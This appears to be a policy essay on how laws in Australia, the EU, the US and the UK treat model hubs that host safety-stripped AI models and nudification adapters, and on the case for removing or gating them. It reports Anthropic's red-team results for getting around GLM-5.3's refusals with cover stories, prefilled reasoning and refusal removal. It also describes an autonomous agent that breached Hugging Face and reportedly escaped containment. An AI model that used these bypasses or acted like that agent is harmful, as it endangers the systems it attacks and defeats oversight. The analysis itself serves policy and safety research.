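The new clause imposes the duty to minimise risk that section 13(3) requires. eSafety described it as binding on all account holders, so it evidently applies outside Australia too. The date of the change is less clear, because ConductAtlas captured the clause in a content policy still dated 10 April 2025. Hugging Face may have added it without changing the date, or eSafety may have announced the change months after it happened.

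If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, eSafety can seek a penalty of up to A$49.5 million per contravention. The maximum for an individual is 30,000 penalty units, or A$9.9 million at the December 2025 rate of A$330 per unit, and a court can fine a company five times as much. A penalty of A$49.5 million would be serious for Hugging Face, which has annualized revenue of about US$150 million, but minor for Nvidia.

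eSafety usually starts with milder measures, such as a request or a formal warning. It cannot ban a service itself. It can ask the Federal Court to order one to stop operating in Australia, but only after at least two failures to comply within 12 months and only if the service poses a significant risk to community safety.

Hugging Face changed its terms without a publicly known formal warning. A January 2026 briefing in eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) reported two formal warnings under the standards, one to a video-chat app and one to a provider of "nudify" websites. It listed Hugging Face among companies that had made changes or promised to. It did not give the number of models removed under the new clause, so the public evidence shows that eSafety changed the terms but not whether this affected what is available on the site.

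eSafety could find out more. It can require a hub to report how many models it has found in breach of its terms on these two kinds of material, and how many complaints it has received about its own compliance. These figures would help outsiders judge enforcement if eSafety published them.

### GitHub's dispute with eSafety

GitHub resisted, and on 6 May 2025 eSafety wrote that it considered GitHub a model distribution platform. It said GitHub was probably breaking section 13(3), because its terms did not require uploaders to minimise risk, and doubted that GitHub was complying with section 15(4). Research had linked the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 to child sexual abuse material, in its training data and in what people generated with it. eSafety understood that the same model, or a very similar one, was still available on GitHub even if the original had gone.

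GitHub replied later that month, eSafety answered on 5 June, and GitHub then sent a further response. The last two rows of the table come from that further response, and eSafety has not released an answer to it.

| GitHub's argument | eSafety's answer |
|---|---|
| Distributing models is not one of the site's purposes | It need only be "a" purpose, and the GitHub Models service shows that it is one |
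| GitHub blocks files over 100 MiB, and its separate system for large files has limits of 2 to 5 GiB | Users can split a model into several files or use the large-file system, so GitHub "allows" uploads even if it is ill-suited to them |
| The site mostly hosts code and documentation, often with links to models elsewhere | Such supporting material counts as part of a "model" |
| GitHub Models is a separate, curated service to which users cannot upload | None released |
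| GitHub fits the code for social media services | None released |

eSafety has the better argument on file sizes. An adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model can take up about 84 MB, which is under even GitHub's lower limit. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has roughly one billion parameters and takes about 2 GB at 16 bits, so it would fit in the large-file system. GitHub may be a poor place to keep a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but the definition has no minimum size.

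eSafety is also probably right about GitHub's purpose, though it chose a weak example. GitHub Models makes models available but does not accept uploads, while the ordinary repositories accept uploads but exist mainly for code. eSafety was combining one condition from each part of the site, which works only if they are a single service. The explanatory statement offers a simpler route. It includes services that generally share code and other open-source material and also allow models on the site, which is close to a description of GitHub.

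GitHub's argument about supporting code is more convincing. The standard treats a model and its "associated content and materials" as separate components of a platform, which suggests that a training script is not a model. Under eSafety's reading, someone who uploads a short script might have to minimise the risk of a model that the script only downloads from elsewhere. eSafety did not need this reading, since it already considered the definition met.

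GitHub also worried that it could not enforce rules against misuse because it does not run the models. This is a fair objection to a duty to monitor how people use models on their own computers, but section 15(4) applies only when a hub learns of misuse. GitHub can learn of misuse from a report without running the model.

GitHub's strongest argument may be that it is a social media service, because the standard does not apply when another code better fits a service's predominant purpose. GitHub pointed out that developers can follow one another, post code and join discussions. But these features mostly support work on software, and socialising is probably not the site's main purpose.

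A better argument might be that GitHub is mainly a place to store and manage files. A service that fits two categories in the standard normally goes into the one closest to its predominant purpose, and "end-user managed hosting service" describes ordinary code repositories quite well. If this argument succeeded, GitHub would avoid the special duties for models in sections 13(3) and 15(4). But it would take on other duties, including scanning for known child abuse images where feasible, which could mean more work overall.

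The released emails end with GitHub's further response, and the outcome is not public. GitHub was not among the companies whose changes eSafety listed in January 2026. In May 2026, GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* still banned projects designed for or promoting child abuse material but did not require uploaders to minimise risk. GitHub may have put such a requirement elsewhere in its terms. Its *Child Sexual Exploitation or Abuse* policy prohibits AI-generated depictions and allows GitHub to match files against known material, but requires nothing of people who upload ordinary image models.

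In a November 2025 letter included in its *LOG 159 Document Set* (2026), eSafety told GitHub that it did not consider the site an age-restricted social media platform. The letter concerned Australia's minimum age for social media accounts, which has a different legal test, so it does not settle what the law requires of GitHub as a model host. eSafety also reminded GitHub that it might have other duties.

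### The EU's notice-and-action rules

The EU's Digital Services Act does not mention AI models. It protects a host from liability for a user's file as long as the host does not know that the file is illegal. Once the host knows, it must act quickly to remove the file or block access to it. EU countries cannot impose a general duty on hosts to monitor everything they store.

Hosts must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A proper notice explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location and includes a statement of good faith. It normally also includes the sender's name and email address, except in cases of child sexual abuse. A notice counts as giving the host knowledge of the illegal content only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must then decide what to do and tell the sender, and if it restricts the content,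 it must give the uploader reasons.

This procedure works well for a sexual deepfake on a model's page, but less well for the model itself. Other EU and national laws determine what is illegal, and no EU law generally bans chatbots whose refusals have been removed. A notice based only on that removal would not oblige Hugging Face to do anything.

An adapter that reproduces a real woman's face is harder to classify. It may break data protection law or a national law protecting a person's image, but a moderator could need legal advice to be sure. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. The directive concerns the images, so the woman would have a stronger claim against a sexual sample picture than against the adapter that made it.

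The DSA also requires online platforms to suspend people who frequently post obviously illegal content, after a warning. This could affect accounts that republish sexual deepfake tools, but only if the tools themselves are illegal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks to society. GitHub had 11 to 12 million in August 2023, far below the threshold. Hugging Face has more than 18 million registered users worldwide, but visitors without accounts also count towards the EU threshold.

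### When a modifier takes on duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. A provider must publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also document the model unless an open-source exemption applies. Providers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat whoever develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository as the provider, and the company hosting the file does not become a provider by storing it.

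A person who modifies a model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Hardly any safety-stripped model comes close to the compute threshold for modifiers. Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for a modifier would be a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. A 12-hour session on a free T4 provides about 10¹⁸ operations. A hobbyist would need about 240,000 such sessions to reach the threshold, or more than 300 years on one card.

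The threshold sensibly exempts people who adapt a model to Finnish or medical notes from reporting to EU regulators. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification affects safety. Removing a model's refusals can cost a few dollars and change its answers to harmful requests almost completely. Under the threshold, the person who does this normally has no more duties as a model provider than someone who changes the model's writing style.

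### The EU ban on nudification systems

In 2026 EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban is part of a package of changes to the AI Act known as the digital omnibus. It was due to apply from 2 December 2026 if the European Parliament and the Council formally adopted the package in time.

The AI Act's existing bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. If the new ban works the same way, it applies most clearly to whoever offers a nudification tool and anyone who uses it. A hub that only stores a file someone else uploaded does not obviously do any of these things. The AI Act also leaves the DSA's protection for hosts in place.

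The ban could still affect hubs indirectly. If offering a tool is illegal, anyone can report it under the DSA, and a hub that ignores a clear notice risks losing its protection from liability. Someone reporting a purpose-built undressing tool would no longer need to find a victim or a sexual image on the page.

This argument is strongest for Spaces, because a Space is a working system with an interface. The AI Act distinguishes AI systems from models, which need further components before people can use them. An uploader could therefore argue that an adapter is only part of a system. The ban's reach also depends on how it treats general image editors. Most of the leading editing models that AI Forensics tested would undress a woman in a photograph, but their makers did not advertise them for that. A ban limited to purpose-built tools would therefore not cover them.

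### Section 230 and the Take It Down Act

American law gives hosts more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. A model that a user uploads probably counts. Section 230 also protects a host that removes material in good faith, so a producer would find it hard to sue Hugging Face for taking down a model.

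Section 230 does not protect hosts from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, and its protection may be weaker when a hub runs a model. If a Space generates a defamatory biography on Hugging Face's processors, a court could decide that the company helped to create the text. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument in a case about recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230, but his remark did not settle the question.

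The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026, websites that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

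The act clearly covers Civitai's image galleries. It probably also covers a sexual sample picture on Hugging Face, if a court accepts that Hugging Face is mainly a forum for user content. It does not cover an adapter, because an adapter is a file of numbers, not a "visual depiction". A woman could use the act to have every sexual picture removed from an adapter's page, but the hub could leave the adapter itself up.

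Federal law also requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it. Like the removal duty, the reporting duty mostly concerns images, so a hub could report all the illegal images it found and still distribute the model that made them.

The US shows little sign of requiring hubs to restrict open weights in general. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. The NO FAKES Act, a narrower proposal that members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would allow legal claims over products designed mainly to make unauthorised digital replicas of a particular person. That description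 closely matches likeness adapters, but the bill does not address whether a chatbot refuses requests.

### The United Kingdom's offence for image generators

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying a child sexual abuse image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers any program or electronic information made or adapted to create such images. An adapter trained for this purpose would clearly qualify, even if it had never produced an image.

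The words "made or adapted" limit the offence. A general image model can often produce illegal images, but its developer did not make it for that purpose. Prosecutors would have a strong case against an uploader who advertised a model for that purpose, and a weaker one against someone who published a general model without filters. The bill protects a host that does not know what it is storing and acts quickly when it finds out.

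The Online Safety Act 2023 also requires services on which users share content to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it swiftly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The act defines content to include "data of any description", which seems broad enough to cover a weights file. But the removal duty applies only to content that amounts to an offence, and publishing a chatbot stripped of its safeguards is not an offence in itself.

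In 2025 Transformer reported that neither the UK nor the US had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual images of adults, although both had made it illegal to share the images. That December, the UK government announced plans to ban nudification tools. A ban on tools designed for undressing people would cover many of the openly labelled adapters on Hugging Face, but a general image editor could again fall outside it.

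### Which harms these laws reach

The table shows what could oblige a host to act on each type of harm. It includes rules that cover only the material a model produces and leave the model itself available.

| Harm | Australia | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | Act on the images and on models used to make them | Remove illegal content after notice; ban on tools due from December 2026 | Report images it knows about | Remove illegal content; bill creates an offence for purpose-built tools |
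| Terrorist material | Act on the material and on models used to make it | Remove material, within an hour if an authority orders it | No general removal duty | Remove illegal content |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | Remove particular images if eSafety orders it | Remove illegal images after notice; ban on tools due from December 2026 | Remove images within 48 hours of a valid request | Remove illegal images |
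| Help with hacking or fraud | No specific duty to act on models | No specific duty to act on models | No specific duty to act on models | No specific duty to act on models |

Even in Australia, the law leaves a large gap in protection for adults. The January 2026 briefing acknowledged that eSafety could seek removal of particular images but could not use the standard against systemic image-based abuse of adults. A hub could therefore comply with the standard while hosting thousands of adapters for making sexual images of actresses, as long as nobody used them to depict children. The problem is not confined to celebrities abroad, since eSafety received 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images in the second half of 2025, up from 25 a year earlier.

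Two other Australian measures might extend hubs' duties. eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) has separate requirements for model distribution platforms, but it concerns pornography and other material unsuitable for children. The government is planning a general "duty of care" for online services. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), this duty would cover designated internet services, the broad category that includes model hubs. Whether it would affect a chatbot whose safeguards have been removed depends on which harms the final law covers.

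None of these laws specifically bans removing a text model's refusals. Australia's standard comes closest because it covers written material, and a chatbot without refusals could produce terrorist instructions or sexual stories about children. If Hugging Face knows that a producer has removed the safeguards against both, eSafety could argue that the company has to enforce its terms.

Hugging Face could argue that one small chatbot poses little risk. In its public statements about the company, eSafety has focused on child abuse images and "nudify" models, and there is no public sign that it has tried to apply the standard to chatbots whose safeguards have been removed.

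Even a successful case would have a narrow effect. A producer could restore only the refusals for child abuse and terrorism. The resulting model might still help with ransomware, fraud and harassment, and Hugging Face would have no clear duty under the Australian standard to remove it.

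## The case for and against removing safety-stripped models

The law rarely specifies what a hub must do with a chatbot modified to no longer refuse requests, so the company that runs the hub has to decide. Both sides accept that such models are easy to make. They disagree about whom taking them down would stop, how much it would harm everyone else, and whether a private company should have that power.

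### The case for removal

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves. But he told Stokel-Walker that this is different from offering the finished models to everyone.

Many people who might misuse a model lack the skill or patience to modify one. On a hub, they can search for a version that is already modified, use download counts to judge which ones other people trust, and open the files in an ordinary desktop program. If the hub deletes the stripped version, people can still use the official model to translate a letter or write a web page. On this view, removal hinders abusers and has very little effect on most other people.

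Open models are also getting better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. When Hugging Face began tolerating stripped models, the best of them were much less capable.

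In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe describes how criminals could manage teams of AI agents that break into a network and spread through it with little supervision. A gang that runs an open model on its own machines has no provider watching for abuse.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

The most detailed public evidence about what such a model can do comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability.

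In one test, the models tried to build complete exploits (code that uses a bug to attack a system) for known bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference that small could easily be chance. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, scored zero.

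An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is more worrying than the 12% result, because up-to-date browsers are already protected against most known bugs. Anthropic reported the new bugs to the browser's maintainer.

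Anthropic then tried three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's refusals in simulated scenarios, with 50 runs for each variant.

| Method | How often GLM-5.3 complied | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model a cover story about a security exercise | 64% | no |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | no |
| Removing the refusals | 100% | yes |

Removing the model's refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reported that on three standard tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the original scored about 90% and the stripped version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. The stripped version kept nearly all of its other abilities.

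Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. Vonk points out that Anthropic does not release its own weights and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But other organisations have found similar abilities in GLM-5.3. The research institute Epoch AI used it to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, though it put the model about four months behind the best American ones.

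CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% on the same browser benchmark, compared with 100% for the best American model. This figure is much higher than Anthropic's 12% because CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success.

Anthropic's results support Woodward's concern about what these models can do, but they weaken the case for removing only the stripped versions. The official GLM-5.3 complied nearly two thirds of the time when the researchers lied to it, and 92% of the time with a method that doesn't change the weights. With so few runs, the difference between 92% and 100% could be due to chance. A hub that deleted every stripped GLM-5.3 and kept the original would still offer most of the same help to anyone who knew these methods.

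### The case for leaving them up

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a free program that removes models' refusals, told Stokel-Walker that removing them only turns a model into "an answering machine". He calls the safety training "censorship". An official model cannot verify who is asking, so it sometimes refuses questions that people ask for lawful reasons and that a stripped model answers, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses or an analyst's question about how a virus works.

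Researchers also need safety-stripped models. A hub building an automatic detector for them would need many examples to test it on. Anthropic could afford to make its own stripped model for $4,400, but a graduate student might have to download one.

It would also be hard for a hub to apply a ban fairly. In Messenger's tests, an official Mistral model complied with more harmful prompts than some stripped models. A hub that deleted a stripped Llama but kept that Mistral model would be punishing the removal of safeguards, regardless of the risk to the public. There may be good reasons to do so, since removing safeguards is a deliberate choice, but the hub could not justify it by the danger alone.

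Saxe makes a broader case against restrictions, even though he considers GLM-5.2 an emergency. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more GPUs, and can check their software with AI before they release it. Attackers can already strip an open model and train it further for hacking, so he expects restrictions to hold back defenders more than attackers. A column in Lawfare goes further, describing keeping dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to concentrate on making computer systems more secure.

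These arguments are stronger for open-weight models in general than for safety-stripped ones. Most defensive work, such as checking code for bugs before release, does not require a model that will also help with fraud. And a government can improve its security whether or not Hugging Face removes safety-stripped models.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

The best-known example of safeguards hindering a defender occurred at Hugging Face in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a data-processing machine, then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models.

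Staff wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company's systems.

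Fortune (2026) reported that the switch to a Chinese model drew even more attention than the attack. At the time, the Trump administration was reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones". Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, warned that restricting defenders while attackers can use capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage.

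The White House AI adviser David Sacks used the breach to argue that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). He also cited a developer who said that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, thought companies should refine their access controls and keep the safeguards. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure than Delangue was, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

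The GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face named was Z.ai's official release, not a safety-stripped version. It had some safeguards, although CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described its performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". Hugging Face staff could have analysed the log in the same way even if the company had already deleted every stripped model on its site. The breach is good evidence for keeping capable open-weight models available, but little evidence for keeping stripped ones.

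The case shows that safeguards can block urgent and lawful work. If GLM-5.2 had also refused to read the log, staff would have had a good reason to want a stripped version. But the commercial providers may have blocked the requests with separate filters, which are not part of an open model's weights.

The breach is equally weak evidence that stripped models cause harm. Hugging Face did not know at first which model the attacker used. According to TechRadar, the attacker was an agent built with OpenAI's technology that had reportedly escaped containment.

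### How much misuse depends on an easy download

Nobody has measured how many people would give up on misusing a model if they could not download a safety-stripped one from a hub. How hard it would be to manage without that download gives some indication.

An experienced team could strip GLM-5.3 for about $1,200, which a free download saves. Renting enough GPUs to run the model would cost about $8.72 an hour at Thunder Compute's prices. Ten hours of use would cost about $87, so the download would save more than 90% of the combined cost of stripping and running the model. A gang that ran it day and night for six months would pay about $38,000 in rent, and stripping the model itself would add only about 3%. Removal would therefore be a serious obstacle to a casual user who insisted on a stripped GLM-5.3, but a trivial one to a well-funded gang.

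Casual users are more likely to use a small model that runs on a laptop, and because they have less skill, they depend much more on ready-made downloads. But small models are also worse at sophisticated attacks. So the people removal would stop most effectively are mostly not those who could do the most damage by hacking.

This may change as small models improve. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. Z.ai would have charged $20.40 for the computing.

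There is little evidence of harm so far. About a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw no sign that much had changed. He became more nervous after a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes ahead. He also pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a hacker with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still need to get people to visit the website.

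The October wave is a poor test of the danger from open models. Security researchers reported the most prominent flaws, in the programming language PHP, after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). The lack of known attacks is weak evidence against that danger, because victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face at first could not identify its attacker's model, even with the full log.

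The evidence for removal is stronger for image models than for text models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Those models run on cheap hardware, and someone who has the picture needs no further technical steps to cause harm. Civitai's ban on models of real people also seems to have hindered users who could not make their own. Someone who wants a phishing email has more alternatives, including lying to an official model.

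Removing stripped models from hubs would also leave commercial sellers in business. The start-up Abliteration AI makes money from models with their refusals removed, according to heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026). The company helps security teams but also creates new opportunities for misuse. A seller that runs the model itself could at least cut off an abusive customer.

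### What gating would cost legitimate users

Andrew Arditi, who helped establish the science behind removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether hubs should allow the resulting models. In 2024 he and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. They estimated that someone could use this finding to remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5. They acknowledged that their method made removing safeguards slightly easier, but did not think it substantially changed the risks from open models.

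"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al., 2024) gives some support to both sides. It helped researchers understand how fragile refusals are, and other people then used it to build tools that let almost anyone remove them. Someone who sees merit in both sides might want hubs to restrict access to stripped models without deleting them.

Hugging Face's existing gates would not do this, because the producer controls them. The hub, or an organisation it trusts, would have to check applicants. AI companies already do something similar with their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use their models that are best at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios'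 *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The breach illustrates the main drawback of removal for professionals. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders only after the attack, and a security team in an emergency cannot wait days for approval. Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, and a team that follows this advice could apply for access in advance. Small charities and freelance researchers are less likely to have done so, and may have trouble proving that they deserve access at all.

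Reviewing applications would take a lot of work, but it would be possible. The openly labelled models that Sokhansanj found had at least 43.1 million downloads. If one download in a hundred led to an application, and each application took five minutes to review, the hub would need about 36,000 hours, or roughly 20 full-time reviewers for a year. Many downloads are repeats or automated, so the workload could be much lower.

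No one has measured how much legitimate use would disappear. Many applications 10a Labs found were general chatbots and document tools, and their developers would probably switch to an official model rather than explain themselves to a reviewer. Some would lose nothing by switching, but others would run into the refusals they were trying to avoid. People who want to discuss sex, drugs or illness privately might also be unwilling to give their names. Hugging Face could get some idea of the loss by gating a sample of stripped models and recording how many users complete the form, although it would not know how many of them told the truth.

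Gating also becomes less effective over time, because one approved user can publish the file elsewhere. If a hub admits 1,000 people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A gate would still be useful for giving defenders a few months' head start, but it makes less sense as a permanent way to keep a model from criminals.

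Strict gating seems hard to justify on this evidence for most small stripped language models, because they are cheap to reproduce and seem to give an attacker only modest extra help. The case is better for stripped versions of the strongest open models, where fewer people would need to apply for access and a delay could give software makers time to fix bugs. But the hub would have to restrict the official model as well, because attackers can so often get its help by lying to it.

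### Private power over public models

A person can want fewer safety-stripped models online and still not want Hugging Face to decide which ones to remove. Hugging Face is the largest hub, so producers lose most of their audience when it removes their models, and its past decisions give some grounds for concern. It removed singing models of Xi Jinping but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, and it never explained why it deleted one stripped version of GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and kept another.

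Other companies and governments can also pressure a hub. Civitai banned models of real people after trouble with its payment processor. SiliconANGLE reported that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, at the US government's request, and the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. If Hugging Face built a system to find and delete every safety-stripped descendant of a Chinese model, the same system could find the harmless descendants. A government that wanted Chinese models gone could then ask Hugging Face to delete them all.

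In July, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed restrictions on Chinese open models, according to TechRadar. Suhail Doshi, who founded the association behind the campaign, said hundreds of companies would "instantly die". Doshi has a stake in the outcome, but many businesses do depend on models they can download.

As Hugging Face's owner, Nvidia would have its own interests in what the hub removes. It sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it profits from their spread. Huang says Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. Nvidia would have to decide complaints about derivatives of its own models and its competitors'. Its business also depends heavily on the US government, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so it might find a government request harder to refuse than an independent Hugging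 Face would.

Nvidia might be too slow to remove dangerous models because they help it sell GPUs, or too quick to remove models that a government dislikes. There is no evidence yet that it would do either.

The companies that favour tighter control also have commercial interests. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face backed Huang's July open letter in support of open weights, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed models, did not. Wright argues that the fear of open models is at least as much about competition as about safety. He may be right about the motives, but GLM-5.3's exploits work regardless of who benefits from publicising them.

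Leaving every safety-stripped model online is also a decision. Hugging Face stores these models, pays to deliver them and helps people find them through its search and trending lists. When it keeps one online, it puts the interests of the producer and users ahead of those of people someone might harm with the model, who have no say. The company also removes spam and sexual deepfakes, so it already judges what belongs on its site.

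The worry about private power therefore supports limiting how a hub decides more strongly than it supports asking the hub to do nothing. Hugging Face could publish a rule on safety-stripped models, apply it equally to derivatives of Nvidia's and Z.ai's models, and give reasons that a producer or a complainant could challenge. At present, a producer whose model is removed cannot tell whether Hugging Face objected to the missing refusals or to a few words in the name.
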